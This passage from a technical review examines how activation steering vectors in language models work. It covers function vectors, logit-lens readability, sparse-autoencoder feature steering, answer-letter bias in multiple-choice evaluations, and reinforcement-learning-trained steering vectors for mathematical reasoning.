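Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information beyond their top words. But their test does not measure how much of the effect comes from the output-aligned part. The probabilities of 100 tokens only weakly constrain a vector with 4,096 entries, so many different vectors decode to nearly the same words, and the search returns only one of them. Matching all 50,000 tokens exactly would recover the vector's direction, because the output vectors span the whole space. The accuracy lost in the last column must therefore come from small errors in the match or from a wrong length, which does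 not affect the decoded probabilities because of the final normalisation.

*AlgoTrace* (2025) applied the same procedure to vectors for reasoning steps. The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens almost always had a smaller effect than the originals. The exception was a vector for comparing or verifying, whose rebuilt version increased the number of comparisons more than the original did.

### Vectors that the lens cannot read

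In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between activations on prompts with and without worked examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens almost never ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. In the most extreme case, a vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%.

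Nadaf takes this as evidence that function vectors act as instructions for a computation rather than as directions towards an answer. The comparison cannot show that, because Nadaf applied the lens to the unsteered model. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, so a low score there shows only that the unsteered model does not begin its answer with the capital. The scoring rules also differ. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was usually five tokens long, whereas the lens succeeded only if it gave the answer's first token immediately.

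Nadaf provides more relevant evidence by applying the lens to the steering vectors themselves. Even when steering accuracy exceeded 90%, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday", and on average at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to the task. But a vector with uninterpretable top tokens can still affect the next-word prediction if a later layer turns it into an output direction.

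*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. One of the vectors for Gemma-2-2B and one for Llama-3.2-3B were unreadable under the logit lens, but they decoded to meaningful words after being multiplied by the fixed matrix that an attention head applies to whatever it copies. Freezing the heads' attention patterns, which determine the positions they copy from, reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, so most of the effect did not depend on changing those positions.

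### Features that promote their own words

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked which features of a sparse autoencoder are useful for steering. They scored each feature in two ways, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's vector:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list.
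- The output score measures how much the feature promotes the list. They amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the best-ranked token from the list. If its rank is r, its probability p and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is the increase in (1 − r/V)p.

Among 100 random features scored per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature for "primary" at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering with it did not introduce the concept into the text, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair, and steering too strongly made the model repeat "hair".

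The "hair" feature makes its own tokens more likely as the next word. The "primary" feature acts as if the word "primary" had just appeared in the text, and later layers predict what should follow. Some features with high values on both scores also worked like the "primary" feature. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Strong steering can make any vector behave like the "hair" feature. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the later layers' response to a steering vector stays below a fixed limit however strong the vector is, because each layer normalises its input. The added vector grows with steering strength, so it eventually outweighs that response.

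Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores predict successful steering. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random instead made no significant difference. This result is nearly circular, since the score and the measure of success are both based on the feature's own top tokens.

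A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the lower ratings published with AxBench for the same kind of feature. Because AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, discarding features also removes concepts, perhaps the hardest ones to steer.

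### Changing the letters of the answers

Researchers often evaluate steering with multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to mistake a shift towards an answer letter for a change in judgement. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, distinguished the two in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

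They computed steering vectors from average activation differences between such situations, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector towards "expected" should promote whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it changes the model's judgement, but should still promote C if it directly biases the model's choice of next word.

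With the original letters, steering raised the log-odds of the target answer by 4.63. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, the vectors still raised the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while their effect on the intended answer ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 weakened the effect in every model. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 to 0.97 and 0.32, respectively. The vectors therefore mostly promoted particular tokens, and only weakly promoted the idea of "the third option". In Qwen, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter when Gao and colleagues combined all the changes of letters, numbers and order.

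They also removed the output-aligned part of each vector. For many prompts, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the activation at the steering layer. This gradient is the letters' output direction carried back through the later layers, as in the Jacobian lens, but for one prompt at a time. They then split each steering vector into a part along the few directions that accounted for at least 90% of these gradients and a remainder.

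The part along the gradients had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%. As with the J-lens vectors, part of this is true by construction. It is more informative that removing the part along the gradients did not make the vector follow the meaning any better. On this task, the remainder contained little that moved the answer, either by letter or by meaning.

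### Effects beyond the first word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They changed only one vector at one layer of the model. A vector at the last layer can only shift the probabilities of the next word, but in Qwen2.5-Math-7B such a vector still raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Training the whole model raised it to 43.8%.

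The last-layer vector aligned best with the output vector of "To" (cosine 0.37) and acted mainly on the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was weaker and the favoured word was "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely next word.

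A vector can therefore improve a long solution just by changing which first word is likely. The same problem affects a result from Todd and colleagues, whose English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of the sentence as well as the word it was asked about. They added the vector at every new token, and a first French word makes further French more likely, so either could explain why the model kept translating.

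Gao and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with freely written answers, using published steering vectors for two Llama-2 chat models. Three language models rated the written answers from 0 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely with those of human judges on a subset. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice scores towards refusal but had no clear effect on the written answers (−0.13 points, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, shifted multiple-choice scores slightly away from sycophancy but made written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic.

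A bias towards answer letters could explain the refusal result but not the sycophancy result, because the written sycophancy answers contain no such letters. The sycophancy vector might still promote flattering words directly. Testing this would require comparing the steered answers with unsteered ones that begin with the same words.

### Where in the network each explanation fits

Tilting explains most of the evidence in the last quarter of the network. Arad and colleagues found that features in the last third of Gemma's layers have high output scores and near-zero input scores. The "hair" feature is typical of these layers.

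Gao and colleagues repeated their letter test at four depths, scaling the vectors to the same length. The effects in the table are changes in the difference between two answers' probabilities, averaged over the five reassignments of letters. The last column is calculated from the other effect and the gap they report between the two.

| Depth of steering | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the intended answers |
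|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the network, the vectors followed the meaning of the answers more than the letters, but by three quarters of the way through they followed only the letters. Depth may also explain an exception in the same study. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the network on this dataset, but at about 75% depth in the main test.

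Results on function vectors are also consistent with the vectors changing later computation, at least up to the middle layers. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors' effect falls sharply when they are added in late layers, even though the direct path to the output is the same from every layer. Nadaf also found that the best layers were early, on average layer 11 of 32 for antonyms in Llama-3.1-8B and between layers 6 and 7 for capitals.

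The vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a tilt can achieve. Training a vector at the last layer should find something close to the best fixed tilt, however an earlier vector might produce it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector reached 29.4%, while vectors at layers 14 and 16 of 28 reached about 40%. If training worked equally well at every layer, the extra 10 points or so must come from later layers computing with the vector.

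The next-to-last layer lies between these cases. Sinii and colleagues conclude that its vector works partly by raising word scores directly and partly through the final layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. The vector reached 36.9% in Qwen. When they added it after the final layer, leaving only the direct path, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When they let it bypass only the final layer's attention, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and the symbols that begin a comment in Python code.

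It is less clear how the middle-layer vectors work. Sinii and colleagues measured how vectors added at different layers change the final activations of Qwen. The average changes from all layers but the last pointed in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them, but had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector. If adding the shared direction alone were enough, training at the last layer could have found it, but it found a different and less effective one. The shared direction may therefore be a result of the changed computation rather than its cause. Sinii and colleagues could not trace the effect of the middle-layer vectors to any single part of the network.
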